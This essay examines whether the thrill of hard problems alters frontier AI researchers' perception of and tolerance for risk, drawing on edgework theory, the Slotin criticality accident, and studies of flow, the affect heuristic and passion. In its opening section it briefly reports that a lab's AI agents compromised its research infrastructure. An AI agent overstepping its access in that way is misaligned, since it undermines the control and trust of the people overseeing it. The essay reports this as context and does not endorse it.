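# How the thrill of hard technical challenges shapes risk tolerance among frontier AI researchers

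## The question, and three ways excitement could change a decision about risk

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models. Their capabilities researchers make models able to do more, and their safety researchers try to keep models reliable and under human control. Many in both groups believe that AI could end in catastrophe, yet they keep building it. The usual explanations begin with money or competition between the companies. A less studied possibility is challenge motivation, the desire to work on a problem because it is hard and absorbing, apart from pay, fame or usefulness. If this desire is strong enough, it might change how dangerous the work looks to researchers, or how much danger they will accept.

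The mismatch between belief and conduct became public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed earlier estimates, including a 10–20% chance of extinction from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

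OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Nine days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an all-out race "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, a line Axios quoted in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accused AI's leaders of inconsistency, writing that they beg the world to make them slow down while their own work speeds AI development up. Pachocki and Amodei had both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter about AI development outrunning human control.

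The charge is partly unfair. A person can want every lab to slow down together but see little use in slowing down alone, and Pachocki has called for binding rules on all of them. Hubinger and Marks do safety research, so staying at Anthropic is a different act for them than for capabilities researchers, whose job is to make the next model stronger and whose choice is the hardest to explain.

### The work, and where risk enters it

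Sholto Douglas, then working on Google's Gemini models, described an AI researcher's job on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. A researcher has a long list of ideas for improving a model, tests one at small scale and then at larger scales, and works out what went wrong. Most of the difficulty lies in that diagnosis and in choosing what to pursue next. The evidence for that choice is poor, because a change that helps a small model can hurt a big one, and past trends may not continue. Douglas thought the best researchers stood out by how fast they got through experiments.

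AI agents have since taken over much of the typing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for each workday of human labour. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. If that division holds, people keep the work that calls for judgment and taste and lose much of the drudgery, which may well make the job more absorbing.

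Frontier AI research would hold a curious person's attention because results come quickly, progress is easy to see, and the people who can do it know that few others can. In a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted as *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results Rises* (JL, 2025), Bradley Olsen and Meghan Bobrowsky found top researchers and executives regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week, many of whom said they did so by choice. Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind said "there doesn't seem to be any kind of natural stopping point". Josh Batson of Anthropic called the subject "the most interesting scientific question in the world right now". Batson aims to understand models faster than they change, so the attraction evidently extends beyond people who make them stronger.

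Long hours are a bad measure of how much challenge motivates researchers, though. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) reported that the extreme schedules seem limited to a small set of sought-after experts, some of them earning seven figures. These experts are rich, in a race, and fascinated by their work, and their hours don't show which of these motivates them.

Most of a researcher's choices carry little danger in themselves. The choices that matter here are whether to start or continue a large training run, whether to widen a model's access to tools, networks or users, and whether to release it. OpenAI made decisions of each kind in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it confined its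 Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. A new, larger run began three weeks later, and Astra was publicly available by 9 September.

Individual researchers seldom make such a decision alone, but they supply the estimates that managers use to decide, and they choose whether to raise an alarm and whether to stay. Douglas explained that labs have to keep doing large runs partly because big models show behaviour that teams cannot learn about from small ones. The experiment with the most uncertain consequences is therefore often the one a curious person most wants to see.

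### Perception, tolerance and who bears the loss

Risk perception is how likely and how bad a person thinks a harm is. Risk tolerance is how much perceived risk that person will accept for a given gain. If two researchers agree that a run has a 3% chance of disaster but disagree about whether to start it, they differ in tolerance. If both would refuse anything above 2%, but one puts the chance at 3% and the other at 1%, they differ in perception.

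Public argument about AI often conflates how large people think a risk is with how much risk they will accept. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, published by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI labs with bridge engineers, who generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. A 10% chance is ten thousand times that. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that nobody should build superintelligent AI, offer a comparison that is only weak evidence of a difference in tolerance, even though AI researchers state the high figure themselves. Bridge engineers can draw on the records of thousands of bridges, while inside a lab, as Axios noted, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something nobody has done before. The 10% is also a forecast for the whole world over years,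 whereas the engineer's figure applies to one structure that the engineer can decline to build.

Imposed risk is risk that falls on people who did not choose it. A solo climber who misjudges a slope bears most of the harm, while a lab that misjudges a model may harm people who never heard of the training run. If the harm is large enough, the researcher is exposed too, but only as one person among billions.

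### A rule, and three ways round it

A simple rule makes it possible to say where excitement could enter. Let B be the benefit of going ahead, L the size of the loss if things go badly, and p the probability of that loss which the decision adds. Go ahead if

B > p × L

and otherwise stop. The word "adds" matters. If a rival would create the same danger anyway, p in this rule is smaller than the headline chance of catastrophe.

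In an invented example, a team is deciding whether to start a run with benefit B = 100 and possible loss L = 5,000, in arbitrary units, and a probability of loss p = 3%. The expected loss is 0.03 × 5,000 = 150, which is more than 100, so the team should not start the run. The break-even probability is B/L, or 2%. Excitement could reverse this decision in three ways.

**Added benefit.** The researchers would love to do the run, and the enjoyment is worth 60 to them. Including it raises B from 100 to 160, which exceeds 150. They have made no error about the danger, and any enjoyment worth more than 50 would have tipped the decision. An observer who knows only the project's ordinary benefit of 100 will think them unusually tolerant of risk, although by their own accounting the benefit outweighs the danger. This reasoning is sound for the solo climber, who bears the danger as well as having the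 pleasure. When the risk is imposed on others, strangers bear most of the danger while the researchers get the enjoyment.

**A lowered estimate.** B stays at 100, but enthusiasm leads the team to judge p at 1.5%. The expected loss falls to 75, so the run goes ahead. The team's risk tolerance has not changed. These researchers would still refuse a risk they believed to be 3%, and they could sincerely describe themselves as cautious. Such underestimates are easy to make in frontier AI because so little constrains the estimate. Batson told the *Journal* that researchers often do not know what training will produce until they have the result, nor exactly what a model will do until it is in use. When an honest estimate could be 1% or 5%, a hopeful person can settle near the low end without ignoring any facts.

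**A moved limit.** Suppose the team had agreed beforehand to stop if p went above 2%, the break-even point. It now believes p is 3%, but the goal is close and it raises the limit to 4%. It has not revised its estimate, and the benefit is still 100, yet at the new limit it would accept an expected loss of up to 200. There can be good reasons to raise a limit. New information might show that the benefit is larger than the team had thought. Nearness can also be a good reason, because a run that is nine-tenths complete needs only the remaining tenth of its resources to finish, so the net gain from continuing has grown. Raising the limit is suspicious when nothing has changed except how near the end is.

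Discounting other people's losses produces the same result without any of these. Suppose the whole loss of 5,000 falls on outsiders and the team counts it at half weight. The team then treats L as 2,500, which makes the expected loss 75, and goes ahead with the run. With these numbers, any weight below two-thirds leads to the same decision. Excitement might encourage such a discount by keeping attention on the problem and off the people affected, but self-interest would be enough. The discount doesn't require callousness either. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argued that what someone personally stands to lose from running a shared risk can be small compared with what they stand to gain, even if they care unusually much about humanity's future.

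The arithmetic also shows that excitement of this strength tips only decisions that were already close. If the loss were ten times larger, at 50,000, and nothing else changed, the expected loss would be 1,500. Adding enjoyment worth 60 to the benefit of 100 would not change the decision, and neither would halving p, which would still leave an expected loss of 750. The break-even limit would be 0.2%, and doubling it to 0.4% would still leave it far below 3%. Excitement alone therefore cannot explain why a researcher who gives everyone's life full weight would do work that they think adds a 10% chance of extinction. Either the researcher does not hold that belief in quite that form, or a much larger consideration offsets the risk. The main rival explanations are money, competition between labs, belief in the benefits of AI, and the fatalistic thought that someone will build it anyway.

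### What different kinds of evidence can show

A decision to go ahead looks the same from outside whichever route led to it. To tell the routes apart, an investigator needs to know what the person believed p to be, what limit they had set and when, and how much they enjoyed the work. No known study has collected all of that from researchers at frontier labs, so the evidence has to come from several incomplete sources.

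Controlled experiments come closest to isolating a lowered estimate of risk. The experimenter can set the true odds, make a task more or less enjoyable, and ask people what they think the odds are. But the stakes are small, and the volunteers have not spent years on the problem. Field studies of climbers and pilots involve real danger and often a limit set in advance, such as the hour at which a climbing party must turn back, so researchers can detect when people move the limit. But climbers mainly put themselves at risk, rather than other people. Sociological theories of voluntary risk-taking can suggest why skilled people seek danger, but not how large the effect is among programmers in a laboratory.

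Weapons physicists and biologists are closer to the AI case, since they did absorbing science whose dangers fell largely on others. The surviving evidence about them is mostly testimony, much of it given after the outcome was known. A scientist who says the problem was too beautiful to leave may be giving the real reason for staying, or the one people will most easily forgive. AI researchers' own accounts have the same weakness, but many of these researchers still work in the industry or have just left it in anger.

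Interviews and surveys are a direct way to study perception. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is useful evidence that concern extends beyond a few people who post about it. However, only seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs at the time, the sample was not random, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part. The interviews covered forecasts, company decisions and regulation, so they provide evidence about what researchers fear but almost none about what they enjoy.

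Unlike interviews, the labs' own records document what people did. They give the start date of a training run, and when a company loosens a published safety threshold, the old and new versions of the document can be compared. Such records can establish that a limit changed, but they seldom show whether the people who changed it were excited, under commercial pressure, or better informed than before.

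## Edgework: a sociological theory of voluntary risk, and how far it fits AI research

Many skydivers and climbers who accept a real chance of death dislike gambling. The sociologist Stephen Lyng tried to explain this in a 1990 article, *Edgework*, and his idea has guided most sociological research on voluntary risk since. If it also describes AI researchers, part of the appeal of a hard training run would be the chance to use skill to control something dangerous.

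### Control at the edge of chaos

Lyng took the word "edgework" from Hunter S. Thompson, a journalist famous for writing about the Hells Angels motorcycle gang and his own drug-taking. *Up in the air* (Rider, 2023) quotes Thompson's view that such risks demand competence: you have "to be good when you take nasty risks, or you'll lose it".

Most of Lyng's own material came from skydivers, whom he had studied with David Snow in the early 1980s. He then searched existing accounts of test piloting, rock climbing, combat, motor racing, drug use and other dangerous pursuits for what they had in common. He concluded that all of them involve "the problem of negotiating the boundary between chaos and order" (quoted in Mascini, Achterberg and colleagues, 2015, *Voluntary risk Seeking in the Risk Society*). The boundary can be between life and death, consciousness and unconsciousness, or sanity and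 madness, and the edgeworker tries to get as close to it as possible without crossing.

An activity counts as edgework only if it poses a clearly observable threat to someone's body, mind or ordered life, and avoiding that harm takes skill. Participants described feelings of self-determination and, after a narrow escape, exhilaration and even omnipotence.

The edgeworkers most valued the chance to use their skills. These included technique, but the central skill was keeping control of a situation "most people would regard as entirely uncontrollable", which depends on not freezing with fear. Many believed that this ability was inborn and rare.

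Edgeworkers dislike gambling because they value skill. In Lyng's phrase, they do not want to "turn their fate over to the roll of dice". A roulette player and a skydiver can both lose everything, but the roulette player can do nothing once the wheel is spinning. Hardie-Bick and Scott describe a study of jumpers at a British parachute centre, which combined 15 months of observation with 14 in-depth interviews. The jumpers similarly worried more about the first thousand feet of the climb, when an engine failure would leave them too low to jump, than about a parachute that opened badly, which they had trained to deal with.

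Control here means the control skydivers believe they have, which Lyng thought was more than they actually had. He drew on psychologist Ellen Langer's work on the illusion of control, in which people acted as if choosing their own lottery numbers improved their odds. Jason Laurendeau's 2006 article in *Sociological Perspectives* used ethnographic data to explore how skydivers create and sustain a belief in their own control.

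The British jumpers are a mixed case. Nearly all carried a device that opens the reserve parachute automatically if the jumper is unconscious, which someone who trusted skill alone would have little reason to carry. But when a man died there in 2004, landing under a parachute too small for him, they blamed his misjudgment, and none admitted to having second thoughts about the sport. They may have been right about the cause, but this way of thinking is risky. If people blame every death on an error, and believe they are too careful to make that error themselves, they will never treat a death as evidence about their own danger, and their estimate of *p* in the previous section's go-ahead rule will stay low whatever happens.

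### Marx, Mead and the escape from routine

Lyng explains in two parts why anyone would want this experience. The first draws on Karl Marx's idea of alienated work. Employers organise production for profit, so most jobs use only a fraction of workers' abilities and give them little say in how they work. Work becomes a way to get a wage, and people look to their leisure for the skilled, self-directed action their jobs lack. Lyng thought this applied to well-paid managers and professionals as much as to factory workers.

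The second part comes from George Herbert Mead, an American social theorist who divided the self into a "me" and an "I". The "me" is the self as a person imagines others see it, with its roles and obligations. The "I" is the self that responds spontaneously. A person needs both, but Lyng argued that modern life overdevelops the "me", until people feel pushed about by social forces they neither understand nor control. In free fall there is no time to wonder what others expect, so the "me" drops away and what remains feels like a truer self. In a passage from his article included in a set of reading notes, *LR 9*, Lyng says that planning gets the edgeworker past the mundane difficulties, to the point where action becomes automatic.

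Mascini and colleagues tested the explanation in two surveys of Dutch citizens, one of 1,302 people and one of 299. People who felt alienated or disenchanted were no more likely than others to do edgework. Individualists were more likely to do it, and so were members of the professional middle class, partly because they valued perseverance and delaying gratification. On this reading, dangerous sport lets professionals practise and display qualities that help them at work.

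The surveys are a better test than more interviews with enthusiasts, but they have weaknesses. Their examples of edgework include bungee jumping, which one of the British skydivers, who had done 107 bungee jumps, dismissed as involving no skill. Kite surfing and off-piste skiing also cost money, so middle-class people are more likely to do them whatever their values. Even so, Lyng's description of the experience has held up better than his explanation of its cause.

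Few employees are less alienated from their work than frontier AI researchers, who have difficult problems and wide discretion, and who use most of what they know. Lyng allowed that some kinds of professional work might meet the need that edgework meets for other people. Taken strictly, his explanation of edgework as a response to alienated labour implies that AI researchers have little reason to seek it out.

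Mellor and Shilling (2021), in *Edgework, Uncertainty, and Social Character*, offer a version of the theory that fits AI researchers better. They argue that edgework was once an escape for the typical employee of the post-war corporation, who depended on colleagues' approval and found relief in activities where it didn't matter. Since then, institutions have come to prize people who treat uncertainty as an opportunity, and edgework has become an approved model of how to behave. Lyng had moved toward this view by 2005, when he wrote that employers and others increasingly wanted the skills people learn in dangerous leisure. A frontier lab would then suit edgeworkers, since the job rewards their temperament. However, Mellor and Shilling reinterpret earlier studies and do not measure whether people of this character accept more risk than others.

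Kidder (2022), in *Reconsidering edgework theory*, separates three things that the concept conflates: what people physically do, what it feels like, and the social structures that support it. Kidder recommends studying how people frame their risk-taking in words. The separation is useful here because a programmer and a skydiver might both describe their work in terms of thrill and mastery, even if their activities had nothing else in common. That shared language alone would not show that either one misjudges danger.

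### Who decides where the edge is

Lyng wrote as if the edge were an objective fact. Laurendeau and Erin Gibbs Van Brunschot, who studied how skydivers police one another, argued in 2006 that the edge is a social construction, and Rider adopts the point. How close is too close depends on a person's skill and on what other jumpers will tolerate.

The British centre enforced the limit both officially and unofficially. The chief instructor could ground a jumper seen flying dangerously. Jumpers seldom reported one another, but they did refuse to go up with people they thought reckless, and told them why. One jumper said that a man many others had refused to jump with became more careful because he wanted to keep jumping. Lyng had reported that risk-takers tend to seek purer forms of the experience, for instance by jumping on drugs or opening the parachute low. The British jumpers called such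 things irresponsible and said that experience had made them more cautious. People tend to present themselves well to an interviewer, but one jumper also said older jumpers had told him that the sport was far wilder in the 1970s and 1980s, when Lyng did his fieldwork. If so, both studies could be accurate, and a community's tolerance for risk can fall a long way in twenty years without the activity losing its appeal.

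Critics have also asked whose experience the theory describes. Rider notes Lyng's own admission that the people first studied were white, middle-class men, and argues that qualities such as "mental toughness" carry masculine assumptions. Rider interviewed 22 women who perform aerial circus and dance. Their safety depended on communication with one another and on riggers and equipment they had learned to trust, so they shared control. Training a frontier model is also group work, so these performers are probably a closer match than Lyng's lone skydiver.

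*From Edgework to Edgeworking* (Obeada, Cronin and Piacentini, 2025) adds class, race and age to the list. The theory suits people with the money and freedom to choose unnecessary danger, but it explains little about those who take risks because they are poor or under pressure. This objection is weaker for AI researchers, who could easily find other work, but it applies fully to everyone outside the lab, because they did not choose to be exposed to the same risk.

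### Louis Slotin's last demonstration

At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, physicists worked near an edge they could measure. Plutonium gives off neutrons, which split more atoms and release more neutrons. A beryllium shell around the plutonium reflects escaping neutrons back in, and if the shell closes far enough, the plutonium reaches criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself. The physicists brought the pieces together by hand, while counters tracked the neutrons, to find out how near they could safely come to that point. Staff compared this sort of work to tickling a dragon's tail.

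The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) describes Slotin as perhaps the world's leading expert in handling dangerous quantities of plutonium. On 21 May 1946 a colleague named Graves, who was due to run experiments while Slotin was away, asked him for a demonstration. Slotin said he lacked the materials, then remembered that some plutonium cores were in the room for other tests and offered to do it "in about two minutes". Raemer Schreiber, who was busy with his own measurements, said he would leave if Slotin did it that fast but stay if he took half an hour. In a report written a week later and reprinted in Malenfant's *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (1996), Schreiber explained that he had been joking, since everyone had confidence in Slotin's ability and judgment.

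A few minutes later, Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* gives the account of Patrick Cleary, a security guard who was in the room. He said Slotin was prying the two halves of the shell apart with a screwdriver to remove the spacers between them when the screwdriver slipped and the halves came together. Slotin threw the top half off at once, and he died nine days later. The physicist Philip Morrison put Slotin's average dose at about 800 roentgens and Graves's at about 200. Six other people received smaller doses.

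Slotin's experiment is a very clear example of what Lyng describes, a skilled man working by hand at a literal boundary between order and chaos. But Slotin was doing a colleague a favour, and none of these accounts mentions a thrill. Morrison called it the "usual hasty and not-much planned experiment". Malenfant, writing fifty years later in the form of a modern safety report, blamed familiarity, because earlier experiments had gone well and people had stopped respecting the hazard. Schreiber denied that Slotin had been criminally negligent, pointing out that he had the monitors running and had provided wedges as a safety device, and that those present had agreed to the procedure by their silence. The case is good evidence that proven skill can make an expert and the people watching him complacent, but it is weak evidence of challenge motivation.

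It was also the second such death in nine months. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose while stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core, with only a guard nearby. Afterwards the laboratory forbade anyone to do hazardous experiments alone, but Paxton (1981) records in *Thirty-Five Years at Pajarito Canyon Site* that hand assembly continued for urgently needed work until Slotin's accident ended it. From April 1947 the staff ran such experiments from a control room a quarter of a mile away.

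Working at a distance let the group try bolder experiments. In 1953 they deliberately pushed a bare uranium assembly called Lady Godiva into a runaway reaction, which had been forbidden when people stood beside the equipment. Lady Godiva produced about a thousand pulses of radiation, which other scientists wanted to use in their research. Twice the operators overshot the safe limit, and the second time they wrecked the assembly. Such a mistake would once have killed people, but the laboratory had protected its physicists by moving them out of range, without needing to make them more timid.

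### When other people share the loss

Edgework can include activities that don't endanger the life of the person doing them. Mellor and Shilling cite a 2005 study by Smith which found that the dispositions of white-water kayakers resembled those of stock market traders. Rider, citing research by Zwick, counts traders among the people whose skill, rationality and control make them good at taking risks. Like kayakers, traders see the results of their decisions quickly, but they don't risk their lives, and much of the loss may fall on an employer or its clients.

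So bodily danger does not seem essential to the appeal. But a shared temperament doesn't show that traders take larger risks with other people's money, or that the appeal of the work is the reason if they do. Bonuses that rise more with gains than they fall with losses could also lead traders to take larger risks. And someone trading their own savings is much closer to the kayaker than a bank's trader is.

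Applying edgework to computer hackers stretches the concept further. A hacker who breaks into a company's network risks prison, while the company and its customers bear most of the damage. Obeada and colleagues note that by 2005 Lyng was willing to count imprisonment, destitution and even embarrassment as penalties for going over the edge. Hacking easily meets that standard, but so does almost any ambitious project that might fail in public, and a concept that broad would no longer distinguish dangerous work from other work.

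People in dangerous occupations, unlike those who take risks for leisure, have a role to keep performing after a frightening experience. Mellor and Shilling describe Lois's research on voluntary search-and-rescue workers, who kept going partly by reinterpreting frightening events that might otherwise have driven them out. An AI researcher who takes warnings of catastrophe seriously but keeps working may do something similar. Rescuers, however, accept danger to reduce someone else's. Some safety researchers can say the same of their work, but capabilities researchers would find that claim harder to make.

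### How much carries over to AI research

Skill, novelty and the sense of belonging to a small group who can do what others cannot all carry over easily to AI research. Lyng also had a category for desk work, and *LR 9* quotes his example of artists who test the limits of the mind through intense work schedules. A researcher who spends 90 hours a week trying to rescue a failing training run fits that description. But the edge here is exhaustion or failure, and the work would be just as gripping if the model were harmless, so someone can be an edgeworker in this sense without being drawn to danger at all.

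Edgework's idea of control applies only in part to AI research. A skydiver needs nearly the same skill to fly well and to survive, but making a training run succeed takes a different skill from keeping the finished model from doing harm. A researcher who has fixed a hundred broken runs has good reason to be confident about fixing runs. If that confidence also makes them more confident that the model is safe, their estimate of *p* falls without any new evidence about safety. Edgework theory makes this plausible, but only experiments on the sense of control can show whether it happens.

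Lyng's edgeworkers dislike gambles, which makes the theory a poor fit for some AI researchers. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and that nothing they do will change it. An edgeworker would avoid that risk. The theory fits researchers who believe their own ability changes the odds, but it fits badly with fatalists who expect someone to build the technology anyway.

Lyng's requirement of a clearly observable threat is harder to satisfy. His later article *Action and edgework* (2014) ties edgework to bodily edges and contrasts it with what the sociologist Erving Goffman called "action", which is risky conduct in which people show others that they can keep their composure. Nothing in an office produces the bodily alarm of free fall. A large training run also lasts far too long for the social self to drop away, and researchers remain aware of what their colleagues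 and rivals think. Goffman's idea may describe a frontier lab better because it includes an audience.

Feedback differs just as much. One of the British skydivers opened his parachute at 3,000 feet and found the lines twisted. He had decided to cut it away if the lines were not clear by 1,000 feet, watched his altimeter, and got the last twist out just above that height. He had a clear stopping rule and knew within seconds whether he had to use it. AI researchers learn quickly whether a change has made a model more capable, but evidence that it has made the world more dangerous may take months to appear and may be hard to trace to any one decision. They therefore get very little practice at judging how close they came to disaster, though they get plenty at succeeding.

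The largest difference is who gets hurt, which affects whether peer pressure can be expected to work. The British jumpers policed behavior that endangered themselves. They were strictest with people who might collide with them, and more forgiving of the hook turn, a fast, low turn before landing that can easily kill a jumper who misjudges it but endangers nobody else. A jumper is safer for refusing to share a plane with a reckless colleague, but an AI researcher who refuses to work with one is no safer if the feared harm is global, and so has less selfish reason to object. Schreiber could have left the room, but the outsiders who would bear most of the loss from AI cannot refuse to take part.

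## Experiments on enjoyment, absorption and the judgment of risk

An ideal experiment would give two groups the same dangerous task, make it fascinating for one group and dull for the other, and ask everyone how dangerous it was and whether they wanted to go on. No known study has done this. Psychologists have instead described a technology as more or less useful, questioned climbers halfway up a rock face, and watched volunteers stick with projects they should have dropped. These studies mostly address whether excitement could lower people's estimates of danger or lead them to move a limit they had set. There is much less evidence on whether people knowingly accept more danger because they love the work.

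### Liking a technology makes it look safer

People who think a technology is useful also tend to think it is safe. In surveys they rate vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and food additives as very risky and not very beneficial. Yet real risks and benefits should, if anything, rise together, because societies tend to ban dangerous activities unless they bring large benefits. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the pattern was linked to how much people liked the thing they were judging. Slovic and others later argued that people consult this overall feeling when judging both risks and benefits, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. Unlike motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence so as to reach the conclusion they want, the affect heuristic doesn't require wanting any particular answer.

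Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested the idea in two experiments. In one, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risk and social benefit of 23 activities and technologies. About half had only five seconds for each rating, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on feeling. For each item, the researchers checked whether students who thought it more beneficial also thought it less risky. A correlation of −1 would mean the two ratings were perfectly opposed, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The average was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. When the researchers instead compared each student's own ratings across the items, the gap was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and of borderline significance.

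The other experiment is more useful because it changed people's opinions instead of just comparing them. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered either risks or benefits. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned any benefits. But only half of the texts changed the rating they targeted in the intended direction. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time.

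For AI researchers, the important question is how perceived benefits affect perceived risk. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the Oregon experiment in a preregistered study of 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. People who read that a technology had large benefits lowered their rating of its risk by an average of 0.62 points. Those who read that its benefits were small also lowered their rating, by 0.14 points, although they were expected to raise it. The difference between the groups, about half a point on a ten-point scale, is the estimated effect of reading about large rather than small benefits.

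It is hard to tell whether a half-point difference would change a decision. In the first section's invented example, the estimated risk of disaster had to fall by a third to change the outcome, and we can't tell from a ten-point scale whether anyone's estimate fell that much.

Neither study showed that feeling causes the shift. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may simply read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". People might also reason, sensibly, that a technology many people depend on is probably well run. The explanation matters for challenge motivation. If people infer danger from how much they like something, it shouldn't matter why they like it, and a researcher who finds a training run fascinating will tend to think it safer. If they infer danger from usefulness, fascination should have no effect, because an absorbing problem need not be useful. The experiments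 can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they changed only how useful or how risky the technologies sounded.

One result from the replication is weak evidence that feeling helps link the two judgments. The researchers asked the American participants how pleasant they felt at that moment. Among those in a better mood, a change in one judgment brought a larger opposite change in the other. But the effect was small, and the researchers had measured people's moods without altering them.

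### Absorption and confidence

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called complete absorption in a task "flow". In flow, action feels effortless, time passes unnoticed and people stop worrying about losing control. It is most likely when a task is hard but within reach, the goal is clear and feedback is immediate, as on a good day of debugging a model.

In a 1991 study of motorcyclists by Falko Rheinberg, riders who felt flow more intensely were less afraid on the road, preferred higher speeds and reported more crashes, which gave reason to doubt flow's reputation as a healthy state. To explain the link, Schüler and Nakamura (2013), in *Does Flow Experience Lead to Risk?*, proposed that effortless action would make people more confident in their ability, and that this confidence would make danger seem smaller.

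In one study, 79 climbers at an outdoor site in Switzerland wore headsets. About halfway up, a researcher asked each climber to find a firm hold and answer questions about flow and how likely they were to skip the next safety hook. A climber who skips one can fall several metres before the rope tightens. The researchers also counted skipped hooks, and 15 of the 79 climbers skipped at least one. Climbers who reported more flow were more likely to have skipped a hook (a correlation of 0.43) and tended to be more confident in their abilities (0.51). The data fitted a model in which flow leads to confidence and confidence leads to risk-taking better than one that started with confidence. In a further study of 102 indoor climbers, those in deeper flow thought less about falling, and confidence again accounted for most of the link.

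Experience seemed to help. Among indoor climbers with five years' experience, the sample average, greater confidence still went with reduced awareness of risk, but the connection became undetectable at about eight and a half years. Experienced climbers got as much confidence from flow as beginners did, and Schüler and Nakamura suggest that knowing which situations are dangerous protected them.

These findings are weaker than they appear. The climbers' awareness of risk was measured mostly by how often they had thought about falling, and someone absorbed in climbing is by definition not thinking about much else. A climber can also put the danger out of mind without believing it is small. The studies measured each person only once, so a third factor such as low anxiety could produce both flow and risk-taking. The count of skipped hooks is the best evidence because it measures what people did.

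The same paper reports a study of 61 kayakers in which beginners in deeper flow rated their river route as less risky. It describes this as underestimating the risk, but the kayakers on average rated the route as considerably more dangerous than five instructors did (2.60 against 1.33 on a seven-point scale). The absorbed beginners were therefore closer to the expert view than the others. Flow may have lowered their perception of risk, but the lower rating was probably more accurate.

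Absorption is unlikely to distort a researcher's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because people don't usually make such estimates in the middle of debugging. By the time a team meets to discuss whether a model is safe, the absorption has passed. Confidence could last longer, because Schüler and Nakamura argue that repeated success turns into a settled belief in one's own ability.

### Control over things left to chance

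Edgework theory left open whether confidence gained from skill at one task carries over to dangers that the skill can't reduce. The classic evidence is Langer's 1975 work on the illusion of control, which Lyng drew on. In one experiment, office workers paid a dollar for a lottery ticket. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. When Langer's team later asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted almost nine dollars on average, and the others wanted about two. In another experiment, students bet on who would draw the higher card, and they bet more against a nervous, badly dressed opponent than against a confident one.

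Langer proposed that people treat a game of chance as a game of skill when it has features typical of skilled tasks, such as choice, practice or a rival. Frontier AI research has all of these features, so if she was right, researchers could easily extend their confidence to outcomes that their skill doesn't control.

The card game is better evidence than the lottery experiment. In the lottery experiment, people who had chosen their ticket might have asked a high price only because they would hate to see it win for somebody else. Both experiments also used pure chance, so any belief in control was mistaken. AI researchers have some control over how their models behave, but nobody knows how much, so an investigator cannot yet show that they overestimate it.

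### Passion and the ability to stop

Someone can judge a danger correctly and accept it anyway because they love what they are doing. The closest research comes from the psychologist Robert Vallerand, who in 2003 distinguished two kinds of passion. People with a harmonious passion freely choose to spend time on an activity, and it fits in with the rest of their lives. People with an obsessive passion feel they have to do it, often because their self-esteem depends on it, and find it hard to stop even when it harms them.

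Vallerand and his colleagues asked cyclists in Quebec about their feelings for the sport and later checked who was still riding in winter, when ice makes the roads dangerous. The winter riders had scored higher on obsessive passion than those who stopped. Cyclists would almost certainly notice the ice, so the winter riders seem to have accepted a known danger rather than underestimated it.

The study cannot show that passion caused the riding. The questionnaire also measures obsessive passion partly by asking whether people struggle to control their urge to do the activity, and such people would be expected to persist. The distinction between harmonious and obsessive passion is still useful because it implies that how much people enjoy something is a poor predictor of whether they will take risks for it. A harmoniously passionate cyclist may love the sport just as much as an obsessive one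 but choose not to ride in January. If AI researchers are similar, challenge motivation would be dangerous mainly in those who can't stop working on a problem.

### Close to the finish

Research on unfinished projects is more extensive and stronger. It began with studies of escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep putting resources into a failing course of action. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) reviewed the many causes that organisational researchers had proposed over 35 years. The best known is the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because of what they have already spent, even though they cannot recover it.

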